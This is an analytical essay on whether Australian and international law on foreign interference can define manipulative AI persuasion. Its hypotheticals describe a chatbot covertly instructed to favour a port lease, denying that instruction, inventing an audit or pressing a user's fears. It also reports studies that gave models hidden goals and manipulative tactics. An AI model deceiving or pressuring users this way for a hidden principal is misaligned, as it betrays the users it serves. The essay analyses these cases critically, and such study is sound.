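# Can the legal line between foreign influence and foreign interference define manipulative AI persuasion?

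## The problem of drawing a line, and the legal distinction on offer

AI persuasion means changing people's beliefs or actions through communication with an AI system, most often a chatbot built on a large language model. Some of it helps people and some of it wrongs them, and researchers have no agreed test for telling the two apart. Democracies have long faced a similar problem with foreign governments, whose diplomats, broadcasters and lobbyists routinely try to sway politics abroad. Several countries have laws that tolerate open foreign influence but forbid or expose foreign interference, which is influence by covert, deceptive, coercive or corrupting means. It is an open question whether the same line could mark where AI persuasion becomes illegitimate. Lawyers have written about the line, philosophers about manipulation and computer scientists about persuasive chatbots, but no settled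 literature brings the three together.

### What one chatbot can do to a voter

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whether the country should lease a port to a foreign company. The chatbot may lay out the main arguments on each side, with their sources. It may argue for the lease and disclose that the firm running the chatbot wants it. It may argue for the lease while posing as neutral, or cite an audit that never took place. Or it may keep raising the voter's fear of losing a job until agreeing is the easiest way to end the conversation. In all but the first case the recommendation is the same, so a rule based only on the recommendation could not distinguish open advocacy from deception or pressure.

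Real systems already cover most of this range. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey guided by more than 100 experts, describes an experiment with 2,190 participants in which short conversations with a language model lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points. The effect was still present two months later. The report also reproduces a phishing email that a different model wrote using an AI-generated profile of its target. It notes that companies have begun placing sponsored content, which is neither a public service nor a fraud, in chatbot conversations.

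Researchers usually describe this range by its two ends, rational persuasion and manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, has transparent goals, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the listener's own scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. They count deception as a special case of manipulation and set coercion apart because it forcibly restricts a person's choices. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) draws much the same contrast and adds that manipulation *often* operates covertly. The word "often" is important here because it allows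 for manipulation that is not hidden. Philosophers disagree about what exactly manipulation requires.

The definitions are fairly clear for extreme cases but much less clear for those in between, as the DeepMind experiments show. As part of nine studies with 10,101 participants in total, the researchers had one model, Gemini 3 Pro, talk with members of the public under two sets of instructions. Both gave the model a covert goal. The first also ordered it to use particular manipulative tactics, while the second gave no such orders and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The second version falls short of rational persuasion as the paper defines it, because the goal is hidden, but the researchers did not tell the model to manipulate. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, and they could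 disagree about cases like this one.

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, considered a ban on all AI persuasion and found it unworkable, because nearly anything may persuade somebody. Their example is the Thai government's support for Thai restaurants abroad, which it hopes will improve opinions of Thailand. A ban broad enough to cover everything of that sort would prohibit a large share of AI. Bengio and colleagues think that even narrower rules, against manipulation, will probably curtail useful educational, emotional and commercial applications. So some line is necessary, and it has to allow a lot of persuasion.

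### Turnbull's formula

The best-known attempt to draw such a line for foreign states comes from Malcolm Turnbull, prime minister of Australia from 2015 to 2018. In August 2016 he commissioned a classified inquiry into foreign interference, and on 5 December 2017 he announced the resulting laws (Cormann, Turnbull and Brandis, 2017, *Joint Press Conference*). Two days later he told Parliament that Australia would not tolerate foreign influence that was "in any way covert, coercive or corrupt", and said, "That is the line that separates legitimate influence from unacceptable interference" (Turnbull, 2017, *Speech introducing the National Security Legislation Amendment (Espionage and Foreign Interference) Bill*).

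Turnbull also said in the speech that interference is unacceptable from friend and foe alike, and that Australia would judge states "by their behaviour in Australia, not who they are". He had no objection to soft power, the pull of an attractive culture or economy, which he saw as a sign that a country was doing something right.

Officials have since turned the formula into definitions. *Countering Foreign Interference in Australia* (2024), a booklet from the Australian Department of Home Affairs, defines interference as activity by, for or with a foreign power that either threatens a person or is "clandestine or deceptive and detrimental to Australia's interests". It defines influence as activity that is open, transparent and respectful of the country's people and democratic systems, with examples including diplomacy, political lobbying and cultural diplomacy. An embassy that lobbies a minister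 in its own name over a trade rule is engaging in permitted influence.

The booklet gives an example of interference. A foreign power secretly directs a member of an Australian community to donate to a politician's campaign. The politician, who now looks favourably on the donor, agrees to take a position that suits the foreign power and never learns who was behind the request. The foreign power and the donor have both committed interference, but the politician has not. If an embassy had openly asked the politician to take the same position, that would have been lobbying.

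The official wordings differ slightly. Turnbull's three terms do not include "deceptive", while the Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Factsheet 2* refers to "covert, deceptive and coercive activities" and leaves corruption out of its definition. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' current web page, *Defining foreign interference*, uses "hidden, dishonest, threatening or corrupting". Some conduct also falls between the categories. A secret contact that harms nobody is not open, so it fails the booklet's description of influence, and it is not detrimental, so it fails the description of interference. A foreign broadcaster that is perfectly open but thoroughly disrespectful does not clearly fit either category. Anyone who wants to use "the legal line" for AI therefore has to choose among several lines that agree on the easy cases.

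### Two legal tools: prohibition and disclosure

The Australian reforms made certain methods a crime and set up a public register, the Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme, under which influence is permitted if its source is disclosed. At the press conference, Attorney-General George Brandis said the new offences were for malicious conduct, whereas the register was "not directed to malicious conduct" and existed so that Australians would know who was trying to influence their politics and on whose behalf.

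In its explanatory memorandum to the 2017 bill, the Australian Government outlined the offences as covering conduct that is covert or deceptive, involves threats, or conceals the foreign principal. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison. The OECD describes the register, by contrast, as a scheme that highlights lawful activity and is not meant to restrict, deter or punish it. For the register, "influence" includes attempts to keep things as they are as well as attempts to change them, however slight the effect. Turnbull insisted that registration carried no stigma, but failing to register can be a crime.

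John Garnaut (2018), a former adviser to Turnbull, told the US House Armed Services Committee that shutting down the "black" is work for counterintelligence and the police, while the "vast array of grey" calls for transparency so that civil society can respond for itself. Other countries have also introduced transparency measures. According to the UK Government's *Factsheet* on its Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, people who try to influence British political decisions or elections at the instruction of a foreign state may have to register.

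A prohibition concerns how someone exerts influence, while a disclosure regime concerns whom they do it for. With AI, disclosing whom the speaker acts for is easily confused with disclosing that the speaker is a machine. A label that only identifies an AI system does not reveal who instructed it or to what end. In an experiment with 1,500 British adults, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that the AI label alone left persuasion practically unchanged, while also disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent and instructions roughly halved it.

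### Principals, agents and audiences

Both tools assume three roles: a principal (the person, company or state on whose behalf someone acts), an agent (whoever does the acting) and an audience (whoever the agent tries to influence). "Agent" has this legal sense throughout, not the AI industry's sense of a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. None of the Australian or New Zealand texts extends these roles to chatbots, so the right-hand column below is a proposal.

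| Role | In foreign influence | In AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | A foreign government, or a party or company tied to it | The developer, which trains the model, or the operator, which deploys it in a product and gives it standing instructions |
| Agent | A lobbyist, donor or journalist acting for the principal | The AI system |
| Audience | A politician, an editor, the voting public | The user |

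The legal distinction fits well when an operator instructs a chatbot to push a product or a policy. The operator resembles a state briefing a lobbyist, and the user is in much the same position as the unwitting politician in the booklet.

The legal distinction fits AI less closely in other respects. A lobbyist for an embassy does not also work for the minister being lobbied, but a chatbot is supposed to work for its user, who is then both its principal and its audience. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that tells someone to stand up. This supports the person's interests if the system is responding to vital signs that suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative manipulation if the system is mainly trying to satisfy an insurer's rules on customer behaviour. The words are the same in both cases, and the benefit may be too, but in the second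 case the insurer is a second principal, and the user may not know about it.

An act of persuasion may also have no principal behind it. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, became convinced through long conversations with the company's language model LaMDA that it was sentient. Burtell and Woodside point out that Google had not wanted LaMDA to convince anyone of that, and for this reason they define AI persuasion without requiring intent. Foreign interference law is of little help in such cases because it assumes that somebody is acting for somebody else.

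### Why the distinction attracts

The legal line is appealing because it depends on how someone exerts influence and mostly not on the opinions they promote. A foreign government may argue badly for a bad policy, as long as it does so openly and without threats or bribes. This would be a considerable advantage for AI, because chatbots discuss many contested subjects. If a criterion required a regulator to decide which political conclusions were correct, most people who disagreed with the regulator would find it intolerable. Bengio and colleagues note a related technical difficulty: developers must define truth before they can train models to give true outputs.

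"Mostly" is needed because deception is one of the forbidden methods, and nobody can identify a deception without deciding that something was false or misleading. Often the falsehood concerns the speaker, as when an agent lies about who is paying. But the Home Affairs booklet also lists spreading disinformation to reduce voters' confidence in elections, and identifying disinformation requires officials to judge content to some extent.

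Legislators have also written the line into statutes, a test few philosophical accounts of manipulation have faced. The statute closest to Turnbull's wording is New Zealand's *Crimes (Countering Foreign Interference) Amendment Act 2025*, in force since 27 November 2025. It defines "improper conduct" as including conduct that is covert, deceptive, coercive or corruptive, and gives examples of each. Covert conduct may include concealing one's identity or obscuring a relationship, and deceptive conduct may include misrepresenting one's purpose. Coercive conduct may include "intimidating, threatening, manipulative, or exploitative behaviour", so the word "manipulative" already appears in the criminal law of foreign interference, though the Act does not define it.

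Improper conduct is only one part of the New Zealand offence. The person must also be acting for a foreign power, and they must know this or be in a position where they ought to. They must intend to compromise a protected national interest, such as the fair conduct of an election, or be reckless about doing so. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Countering foreign interference* stresses that people who act for a foreign state openly, transparently and lawfully commit no offence. Applying only the phrase "covert, coercive or corrupt" to chatbots keeps the description of the method but drops the conditions that keep the offence narrow. Those conditions matter because much of ordinary life is covert in some sense, such as a surprise party or a sealed bid, and the law excludes it partly by requiring more than secrecy.

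### Four tests for a criterion

Four requirements seem reasonable for judging whether the legal line between foreign influence and foreign interference can also define manipulative AI persuasion.

A good criterion sorts the clear cases correctly. It should classify a chatbot that gives a voter honest reasons as acceptable and one that invents an audit as manipulative, just as the Australian definitions classify the embassy's open lobbying as influence and the secretly directed donation as interference. This is a low bar, but it rules out some candidates, including any criterion that treats effectiveness itself as the offence, because good reasons are effective too.

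An outsider must also be able to apply the line using the available evidence. In *Defining Foreign Influence and Interference* (2024), written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Ofer Fridman writes that the target of foreign influence usually doesn't know the true intent behind it, and he thinks basing a definition on intent is misleading and counterproductive. Evidence about AI systems is in one respect easier to get, because an operator's standing instructions exist as text, unlike a diplomat's intentions. Akbulut and colleagues also observe that testers can reliably record a model's behaviour before its release. But users rarely see the instructions, and nobody else sees a conversation between one person and a chatbot unless someone keeps and inspects the logs.

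The criterion should track what makes manipulation wrong, not just something that tends to accompany it. Akbulut and colleagues separate process harm, the wrong done by subverting someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, the damage that may follow. A chatbot that tricks a person into a healthier diet causes process harm without outcome harm. As they read it, the EU's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes, since it prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The Australian line focuses mainly on process, which seems closer to what makes manipulation wrong. It is much less certain that *secrecy* is the right part of the process to focus on. According to Fridman's survey, many official approaches are based simply on the assumption that transparency implies legitimacy.

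Finally, the criterion has to resist evasion and abuse. *Cyber-Enabled Foreign Influence and Interference*, an Australian Army Research Centre article by an individual author, identifies what it calls the one distinct flaw in Australia's approach. A state that openly amplifies conspiracy theories is not covert, not really coercive, and corrupting only in the broadest sense, so the approach does not cover it. An operator could try the same thing by disclosing its sponsor at the start of a conversation and then manipulating the user.

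Those who enforce the rule can also abuse it. Ross (2022), in *The Weight of a Word*, argues that the Australian offences seem excessive where they reach covert conduct that is neither coercive nor deceptive. In *Foreign Interference and the Incremental Chilling of Free Speech*, Sorial, Morris and Greste (2025) object to the effect on speech. New Zealand's Act has a partial safeguard, under which protest, advocacy or dissent is not by itself enough to infer that someone meant to harm a national interest. A rule against manipulative AI would need something comparable, because a government that dislikes what chatbots tell its citizens will be tempted to call it manipulation.

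## What Australian law means by covert and deceptive conduct

Parliament turned Turnbull's formula into criminal law in 2018, in Division 92 of Australia's Criminal Code. Four of the division's nine offences deal with supporting or funding foreign intelligence agencies, and the other five deal with interference itself.

| Offence | Conduct, in addition to the foreign link | State of mind about the influence | Maximum sentence |
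|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional interference, general: s 92.2(1) | Some part is covert, deceptive or threatening | Intends it | 20 years |
| Intentional interference, targeted person: s 92.2(2) | The defendant hides the foreign link from the person they want to influence | Intends it | 20 years |
| Reckless interference, general: s 92.3(1) | As for s 92.2(1) | Reckless about it | 15 years |
| Reckless interference, targeted person: s 92.3(2) | As for s 92.2(2) | Reckless about it | 15 years |
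| Preparation: s 92.4 | Preparing or planning any of the above | Intends to prepare or plan | 10 years |

### The general offence, element by element

For the offence in the first row, the prosecution must prove that the defendant's conduct was linked to a foreign principal, that the defendant intended one of four results, and that some part of the conduct was covert, deceptive or threatening.

"Foreign principal" includes not only foreign governments but also foreign political parties and other political organisations, public international organisations, terrorist groups, and bodies that any of these control. The required link exists if the defendant acts on the principal's behalf or in collaboration with it, or if the principal directs, funds or supervises the conduct. The World Socialist Web Site's *Australian government plans harsher foreign interference laws* (2026) objects that "collaboration"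 is undefined and could extend to consultation or online communication. The outlet belongs to an international political organisation, so it has a stake in how the term is defined.

The four results are influencing a political or governmental process, influencing how someone exercises an Australian democratic or political right or duty, supporting a foreign principal's intelligence activities, and prejudicing national security. Only the last refers to harm. Someone who secretly lobbies for a policy that would benefit Australia still intends to influence a political process. This makes the offence wider than both the Home Affairs booklet's definition of interference and New Zealand's offence, neither of which covers secret influence alone.

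The Code defines deception as intentional or reckless deception, by words or other conduct, including deception about anyone's intentions. The definition also covers causing a computer to respond in a way the person has no authority to cause, so a person who tricks a chatbot into ignoring its restrictions may be deceiving in the statutory sense. It does not mention the reverse case, in which a machine misleads a person, but an operator who used a chatbot to mislead somebody would arguably be deceiving by "other conduct".

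The two threatening means are narrow. The first is a threat of serious harm, which can include significant psychological harm but not ordinary distress, grief, fear or anger. The second is a demand with menaces, which is roughly blackmail. The threat must be likely to make a person of normal courage act unwillingly, or to make the target do so because of a particular weakness the defendant knows about. Parliament of Australia's *National Security Legislation Amendment (Espionage and Foreign Interference) Bill 2017 Explanatory Memorandum* (2017) gives the examples of threatening to bankrupt a business or to have a relative's visa refused. Corruption, the third of Turnbull's terms, is not among the means.

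The name "intentional interference" is slightly misleading, because the defendant must intend the conduct and the result but need only be reckless about the foreign link and the covertness. A person is reckless if they know of a substantial risk and take it when, given what they know, doing so is unjustifiable. In the memorandum's example, a person who takes instructions from a go-between can be guilty without ever meeting a foreign official, if they were aware of a substantial risk that the go-between was working for one. They don't need to know which country was involved.

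### Hiding the link from the person influenced

For the targeted-person offences, the defendant has to conceal the foreign link from the person they are trying to influence, or fail to disclose it. The conduct does not otherwise have to be covert, deceptive or threatening, but the influence has to concern a political process or that person's political rights and duties.

In the memorandum's example, officials of "Country D" pay a woman to persuade an Australian political party to support free trade with their country. She meets the party's leaders and presents herself only as an Australian citizen. She commits an offence with a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison, even though nothing in the example suggests that her facts are wrong or her arguments bad, and free trade with Country D might be a good policy. The government justified this on the ground that a minister or the whole Cabinet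 could otherwise make a decision under foreign influence without knowing it.

When the Australian Parliament's intelligence committee examined the bill in 2018, Australian Lawyers for Human Rights, an advocacy group, objected that this offence could punish "kindly and benign" influence. The group also asked whom a speaker should notify if the target is the Australian public, and whether a statement on a website would be enough. Notification is a real difficulty for a newspaper campaign, but much less of one for a chatbot, which talks to one user at a time and can tell each of them whatever the law requires.

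The targeted offence also requires that something be hidden from the person influenced, while under the general offence it may be hidden from anyone. A lobbyist could tell a minister whom she represents, but if she arranged the meeting through coded messages to her foreign employer, part of her conduct would still be covert. Entering the arrangement on the public register of foreign influence would not necessarily change that, since the Attorney-General's Department told the committee that registered activities can still be covert.

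### Whether secrecy is enough

Division 92 defines "deception" and "menaces" but not "covert". The memorandum gives the word a broad meaning, covering conduct that is "hidden or secret, or lacking transparency". Its examples are moving to an encrypted messaging service to hide contact with the foreign principal, meeting in a concealed place, communicating in code, leaving messages for collection, and secretly copying documents or listening to private conversations for a foreign principal.

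This can be read broadly, so that secrecy is enough whatever the reason for it. On a narrower reading, the secrecy must also be nefarious, meaning wrongful in some further way. The gloss favours the broad reading, because lack of transparency covers many innocent things. Most of the examples sound more like spying, which favours the narrow reading. A defence lawyer could add that "covert" appears beside deception, threats and blackmail in an offence that carries 20 years in prison, so Parliament presumably meant something similarly serious. A prosecutor could reply that the Code lists covert conduct separately from deception, and that Parliament could have written "wrongfully covert" if it had meant that.

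The courts have not settled the matter. In *Zhang v Commissioner of Police* (2021), a parliamentary staffer challenged the offences in the High Court, but, as Ross explains, the Court did not have to decide whether they were valid. The matter came up again in *R v Csergo*, after police accused Alexander Csergo, a Sydney marketing director, of selling information to Chinese spies. According to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *The Offence of Reckless Foreign Interference in Australia*, he faced one count of reckless interference and denied it. Jake Blight, who reviewed the laws as Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, told LSJ Online, a magazine for lawyers, that the meaning of "covert" was still unclear in 2026. He referred to *Zhang* and to the prosecution's closing address in *Csergo* on whether the conduct must be nefarious or merely secretive. He advised solicitors to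 consider what the word would mean for their own clients, because businesses often keep their dealings secret.

Journalists have the same problem. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, told the parliamentary committee that an investigative journalist might work covertly with someone acting for a foreign principal to influence Australian politics. It asked for a public-interest defence. The department answered that conduct in the public interest was unlikely to fall within the offences. This is not very reassuring, because no element of the offences refers to the public interest. The department's answer holds only if "covert" already excludes secrecy for honourable reasons, which is the point in dispute.

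### Ross's case against punishing honest secrecy

Ross begins his objection to criminalising honest secrecy with international law, which condemns coercion and deception but not what he calls benign covert behaviour. He thinks Australia is trying to make up for gaps in that law by controlling how its own citizens deal with foreigners, although other measures are available. He expects a future constitutional challenge to focus on the word "covert" and the burden it places on the implied freedom of political communication, a limit on legislation that the High Court derives from the constitution.

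The government had several reasons for including covert conduct. Before 2018, Australia had no offence for foreign activity that fell short of espionage but was meant to harm national security or influence politics. The department told the committee that this had created a "permissive operating environment for malicious foreign actors". The Parliament of Australia's memorandum adds that interference can reduce confidence in political institutions and obscure information that voters might have used. It also says the offences protect human rights, especially the right to vote "without undue influence or coercion of any kind".

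The point about voters' information is the strongest of the government's reasons, because knowing who is behind an argument helps a listener decide how hard to check it. A voter who does not know that a foreign government is paying the speaker lacks something useful, even if every sentence is true. But this reason justifies only part of the law, because a voter who already knows about the payment loses nothing when the speaker and the government exchange encrypted messages. It therefore supports the targeted-person offence better than it supports the general ban on covert conduct, and Ross's objection is most convincing where the secrecy keeps nothing from the listener.

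### The 2026 review and the prosecutions so far

Blight began his review in February 2025. In the *Issues Paper* (2025) from his office, the INSLM, he asked, among other things, whether the elements of the offences were certain and clear. The Attorney-General tabled Blight's final report, INSLM's *Espionage, Foreign Interference and Related Offences* (2026), on 23 July 2026. Blight found most of the offences necessary, given a growing threat from foreign actors, but thought parts of the scheme too complex, too broad or redundant. His 20 recommendations included clarifying the scope of the interference offences. In a media release, INSLM's *Call for stronger laws on transnational repression*, he specified that these offences should not cover journalism merely because it involves ordinary professional confidentiality.

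Blight's most basic criticism is that foreign interference, as the Code defines it, requires no actual interference. Any conduct with the required intention, foreign link and means is enough. The government intended this, and its memorandum notes that a person can be guilty of the targeted offence even if the influence could never have worked. The preparation offence extends liability further back, to what Blight calls "preparing to prepare", and he recommended repealing that offence. The parliamentary committee had rejected the same proposal from the Law Council in 2018 because it wanted the authorities to be able to step in early.

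Prosecutors used the preparation offence against Di Sanh Duong. According to Blight, Duong arranged a photo opportunity with a minister in case the minister later became more senior. Duong was the first person convicted under the interference laws, and SBS News' *More Australians targeted for espionage and foreign interference than ever before* reports a sentence of at least 12 months in prison.

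LSJ Online calls Duong's the only foreign interference conviction, but the World Socialist Web Site counts two convictions under the 2018 laws and five prosecutions still under way. The count of two may include an espionage conviction, since the same laws cover espionage, or it may include Csergo's, so neither count shows how his trial ended.

Some of the cases also have little to do with persuasion. Csergo's case concerned the sale of information. *Chinese nationals charged with foreign interference* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that police charged two people in February 2026 with covertly collecting information about a Buddhist association in Canberra. A ruling on what "covert" means in a case like that might be of little use in judging a hidden attempt to change someone's mind.

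In the government's initial response to the review, a spokesperson for Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said it would "carefully consider" the recommendations, which does not commit it to adopting any of them. Blight had hoped for a full response before his term ended in November 2026.

### A continuum or a threshold

Some critics doubt that a line between influence and interference is the right tool. Katherine Mansted, in *The Domestic Security Grey Zone* (2021), a paper for the Australian National University's National Security College, argues for a continuum of risk instead. A community newspaper might reprint a foreign state's news articles for free, later come to depend on advertising from that state's companies, and eventually drop a columnist after a call from the consulate. The risk grows at each stage, but it is hard to say when influence becomes interference. A government that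 uses a continuum can respond early and mildly, for instance with advice or a request for disclosure.

One reply is that criminal law needs a threshold, because a court has to convict or acquit and people are entitled to know in advance what could send them to prison. In a related point about espionage, Blight objects that when guilt depends on whether an official has stamped a document as classified, officials can set the boundaries of the crime and move them whenever they like. A risk score would have the same defect if guilt depended on it.

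These positions are compatible if the continuum is used to decide which conduct needs attention and the threshold to decide which conduct to punish. A developer testing a chatbot could grade its behaviour from harmless to alarming, but a regulator would need a rule to fine the developer. Lawyers disagree about whether covert conduct is bad in itself or only when the secrecy serves something bad, and anyone placing a case on a scale of risk has to answer the same question.

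### A chatbot with a secret instruction

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about leasing a port to a foreign company. The chatbot's operator, a domestic firm, has told it to favour the lease and not to reveal this instruction. The chatbot uses only true facts. No Australian offence applies, because there is no foreign principal, but we can treat the operator as one and check the remaining elements.

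The conduct is easy to identify because the operator wrote the instruction and put the chatbot into service. Cases where nobody gave an instruction raise separate questions about intention. The link to a principal is just as easy to identify, since the operator directs, funds and supervises the chatbot. But every commercial chatbot has such a link to its operator, so this element doesn't narrow the field as it does in the original offence, where it excludes nearly everyone.

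The purpose element excludes purely commercial persuasion, however devious. An operator that only wants to sell port equipment therefore falls outside the analogy with Division 92, while one that wants to change how people vote or what they demand of Parliament has a political purpose in the sense of the Code. An operator that did not care about politics but knew of a substantial risk of swaying votes could still satisfy the reckless version. Neither version requires proof that any user changed their mind, which helps because that is very hard to show for one conversation.

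On the broad reading of "covert", the instruction qualifies because users cannot see it. But so does every other confidential instruction, including one that tells a chatbot to be polite or to avoid discussing competitors, and an operator may keep its instructions private simply to stop rivals copying them. The broad reading therefore needs the purpose element to avoid condemning most of the industry. On the narrow reading, we would have to ask whether hiding this particular instruction is wrongful. It probably is, since the user relies on the chatbot for a fair answer and the instruction exists to prevent one. However, that judgement depends on a view about what chatbots owe their users, which the word "covert" does not supply.

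Whether the conduct is deceptive depends on what the user is told. If the user asks whether the chatbot has been told to take a side and it falsely says no, it misrepresents the operator's intentions, which the Code's definition expressly covers. If the user never asks, the prosecution would have to argue that presenting the product as a general assistant amounts to a claim of neutrality. That argument is plausible for a service advertised as impartial but weaker for one that carries a lobby group's logo.

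The targeted-person offence requires disclosure of whom the speaker acts for, but the user may already know which company runs the chatbot. On a literal reading, showing the company's name at the top of the screen could satisfy this requirement even if the instruction to favour the lease stayed secret. The offence would work better if an undisclosed port company were paying the operator. To cover cases with no such hidden company, a rule for AI would have to require disclosure of the instruction as well as whom the chatbot acts for.

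Suppose the operator instead has the chatbot announce at the start that it has instructions to argue for the lease. The chatbot is then no longer acting covertly or concealing those instructions from the user. If it invents an audit, it is still deceptive. But if it keeps returning to the user's fear of losing a job until the user gives in, without saying anything false, it is neither covert nor deceptive. It has not threatened serious harm or made a demand with menaces either, so none of the means in Division 92 covers its conduct.

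## Coercion between states, and pressure from a chatbot

Turnbull's formula also forbids coercion, which Division 92 covers only in its harshest forms. An older and more general rule of international law forbids states from coercing one another on matters that are theirs to decide. That rule looks like a promising model for AI because it concerns pressure on a choice, whether open or covert.

### The rule of non-intervention

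The leading case is *Nicaragua v United States*, in which the International Court of Justice (1986) ruled on American support for the contras, an armed movement fighting Nicaragua's government, and on the mining of Nicaraguan ports. According to the Court, a prohibited intervention has two elements. It concerns a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy, and it uses coercion, which "forms the very essence of" prohibited intervention. The Court did not define coercion and described only the aspects of the rule that seemed relevant to the dispute. Mining a harbour is coercive on any definition. Denmark has pointed out that neither treaties nor customary law defines the term.

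Confusingly, interference is the crime in Australia, but in international law the unlawful act is "intervention", and "interference" can refer to lawful meddling.

Open propaganda about an election concerns a matter that a state may decide freely, but it is rarely coercive. In *Did Russian Cyber Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?*, Jens Ohlin (2017) writes that coercion is usually understood as a demand with a consequence attached, such as "do this, or else you will suffer that." Voice of America broadcasts do not take this form, and neither do South Korea's loudspeaker broadcasts to the North. Vladimir Putin could have gone on Russian state television and urged Americans to vote for Donald Trump without breaking the rule.

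Hiding the sponsor does not make propaganda coercive either. Nobody threatens the unwitting politician in the Home Affairs booklet's example, so the rule of non-intervention, as most lawyers read it, does not cover that case.

The rule also does not bind companies. The Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* excludes individuals and private groups unless international law attributes their conduct to a state. Florian Bayer considers the awkward case of a foreign billionaire who uses his own social media platform to help an extremist party. A firm that runs a chatbot would usually fall outside the rule because its conduct is not attributable to a state, so we can borrow only the rule's idea of coercion.

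### Whether deception can be coercive

Gary Corn, in *Covert Deception, Strategic Fraud, and the Rule of Prohibited Intervention*, argues that large-scale covert deception should count as coercion. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. The rule exists to protect a state's free will over its own affairs, so we should understand coercion as whatever subverts that will.
2. A threat is only one way to subvert it. Nothing in the *Nicaragua* judgment makes a threat necessary, and the Court was mainly concerned with the use of force.
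3. Deception is another way, as domestic law already recognises. In English law since at least 1779, someone who tricks an owner into handing over property can be guilty of larceny, because fraud takes the place of force.
4. Principles that the world's main legal systems share can help to interpret international rules. States may therefore treat covert deception about a protected matter, such as an election, as coercive.

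The first two steps depend on what coercion is. Marko Milanovic, in *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law*, distinguishes two models. In coercion as extortion, a state demands a concession and threatens or inflicts harm to get it. In coercion as control, it deprives another state of control over its own choices. Secret deception does not fit the extortion model but might fit the control model. CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, an online reference from a NATO-linked cyber defence centre, includes one government's definition of coercion as control, under which a coercive act must "effectively deprive the State of the ability to control" its sovereign affairs. That government's first example is a foreign state manipulating an electoral system to alter the result. This is an easier case than Corn's because altering the count takes the decision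 away from voters, whereas voters who are lied to still make the decision, but on bad information.

One objection to Corn's third step is that it would also cover ordinary lying. If a falsehood removes a voter's control over a choice, so does a local candidate's lie about a tax plan or an ambassador's exaggeration of a trade deal's benefits. Corn recognizes this risk and proposes several limits. The deception must be covert, because a country can put open influence in context and answer it. The foreign state must intend to affect a matter reserved to its target, and the potential impact must be serious enough given the importance of that matter. Corn gives elections so much weight that he would presume covert deception of the electorate to be unlawful. One of his examples is a false report, spreading on the eve of a close vote, that a candidate has withdrawn.

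These limits make the proposal more workable, but I don't think they answer the objection. They identify which deceptions are serious enough for international law to address, yet a trivial lie takes just as much control from the person who believes it. The larceny example has a similar weakness. Fraud can replace force in that crime because both undermine the owner's consent, but that doesn't make them the same thing. It seems simpler to treat deception as a separate wrong, as the Australian Code does. Corn needs deception to count as coercion because the *Nicaragua* test has no other category for it, and a rule for AI could add one. The requirement of serious national impact would also work badly for AI, because a chatbot's lie could ruin one user without affecting any country.

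Governments disagree about whether disinformation can be coercive. *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Disinformation and International Law* (Benincasa, 2023) reports that Canada and Finland think it cannot, while Poland and New Zealand think a broad campaign can be coercive if it affects a sovereign function. Germany gives the example of online disinformation that incites riots and so keeps people from voting, which has more in common with supporting insurgents than with changing minds. Austria has gone further. Its 2024 position paper, according to *International law and the challenge of disinformation* (Smulders, 2026), treats a disinformation campaign as intervention if false claims of corruption sow distrust and eventually bring down a government. Smulders nevertheless finds the prevailing reading of the law conservative, and argues for one that gives more weight to how the foreign state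 behaves.

### Ohlin's alternative

Ohlin doubts that coercion explains what was wrong with Russia's campaign in the 2016 American election, because it is hard to identify what Russia threatened voters with. Russia may have been implicitly threatening Hillary Clinton with more leaks, but it is unclear that anyone made such a threat. In a later essay, *A Roadmap for Fighting Election Interference*, Ohlin calls disinformation campaigns "corrosive, not coercive".

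He argues that the harm is a violation of a people's right to determine its own future, which a democracy exercises through elections. This right justifies rules about who may vote and who may fund a campaign. Foreigners may say openly which candidate they prefer, but they violate the right if they take part systematically and covertly. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that posted under false identities, designed its messages to look American. Russian intelligence published hacked emails under the name "DC Leaks" so that the leak would seem to come from a Washington insider. In both cases, outsiders posed as members of the public that was entitled to decide the election.

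Ohlin therefore proposes transparency as the remedy. He wants social media companies to label political posts from abroad, whatever the posts say, so nobody has to decide which are true. He suggests that the companies could presume an account to be foreign until its owner shows otherwise. His focus on how outsiders take part also improves on his earlier argument that Russia had substituted its own will for that of the American people. That argument required guessing what Americans would have chosen without Russia's involvement, which we can't easily know.

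A drawback of Ohlin's view is that an identical falsehood from a domestic source is not a violation. He accepts this because he regards foreign interference as a distinct harm, and he separately supports flags on false domestic posts. Applied to AI, his view suits a network of automated accounts that pose as local voters. It is much less useful for a private conversation with a chatbot, because someone who has opened an app to talk to an AI system already knows what a label would tell them.

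### Threats, inducements and emotional pressure

One person can press another to agree through threats, inducements or emotional pressure. A threat makes the other person worse off if they refuse, and an inducement makes them better off if they accept. Emotional pressure makes refusing feel bad, for example by arousing guilt or fear, and need not involve any further penalty or reward.

Threats and inducements are harder to tell apart than this suggests, because "worse off" requires a baseline. Ohlin notes that some philosophers use the normal or expected course of events as the baseline, while others think every baseline is arbitrary. Mitchell Berman instead holds that coercion involves threatening to do something impermissible.

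In *NFIB v Sebelius*, the US Supreme Court found that Congress had coerced the states by telling them to expand Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, or risk losing all their federal Medicaid money. Congress had no duty to provide the money, but the Court reasoned that the states had no real option except to agree, because the funds made up as much as a tenth of a state's budget. The Court had earlier allowed Congress to threaten 5% of the states' federal highway funds. On this reasoning, withdrawing a benefit can be coercive if the other party depends on it heavily enough.

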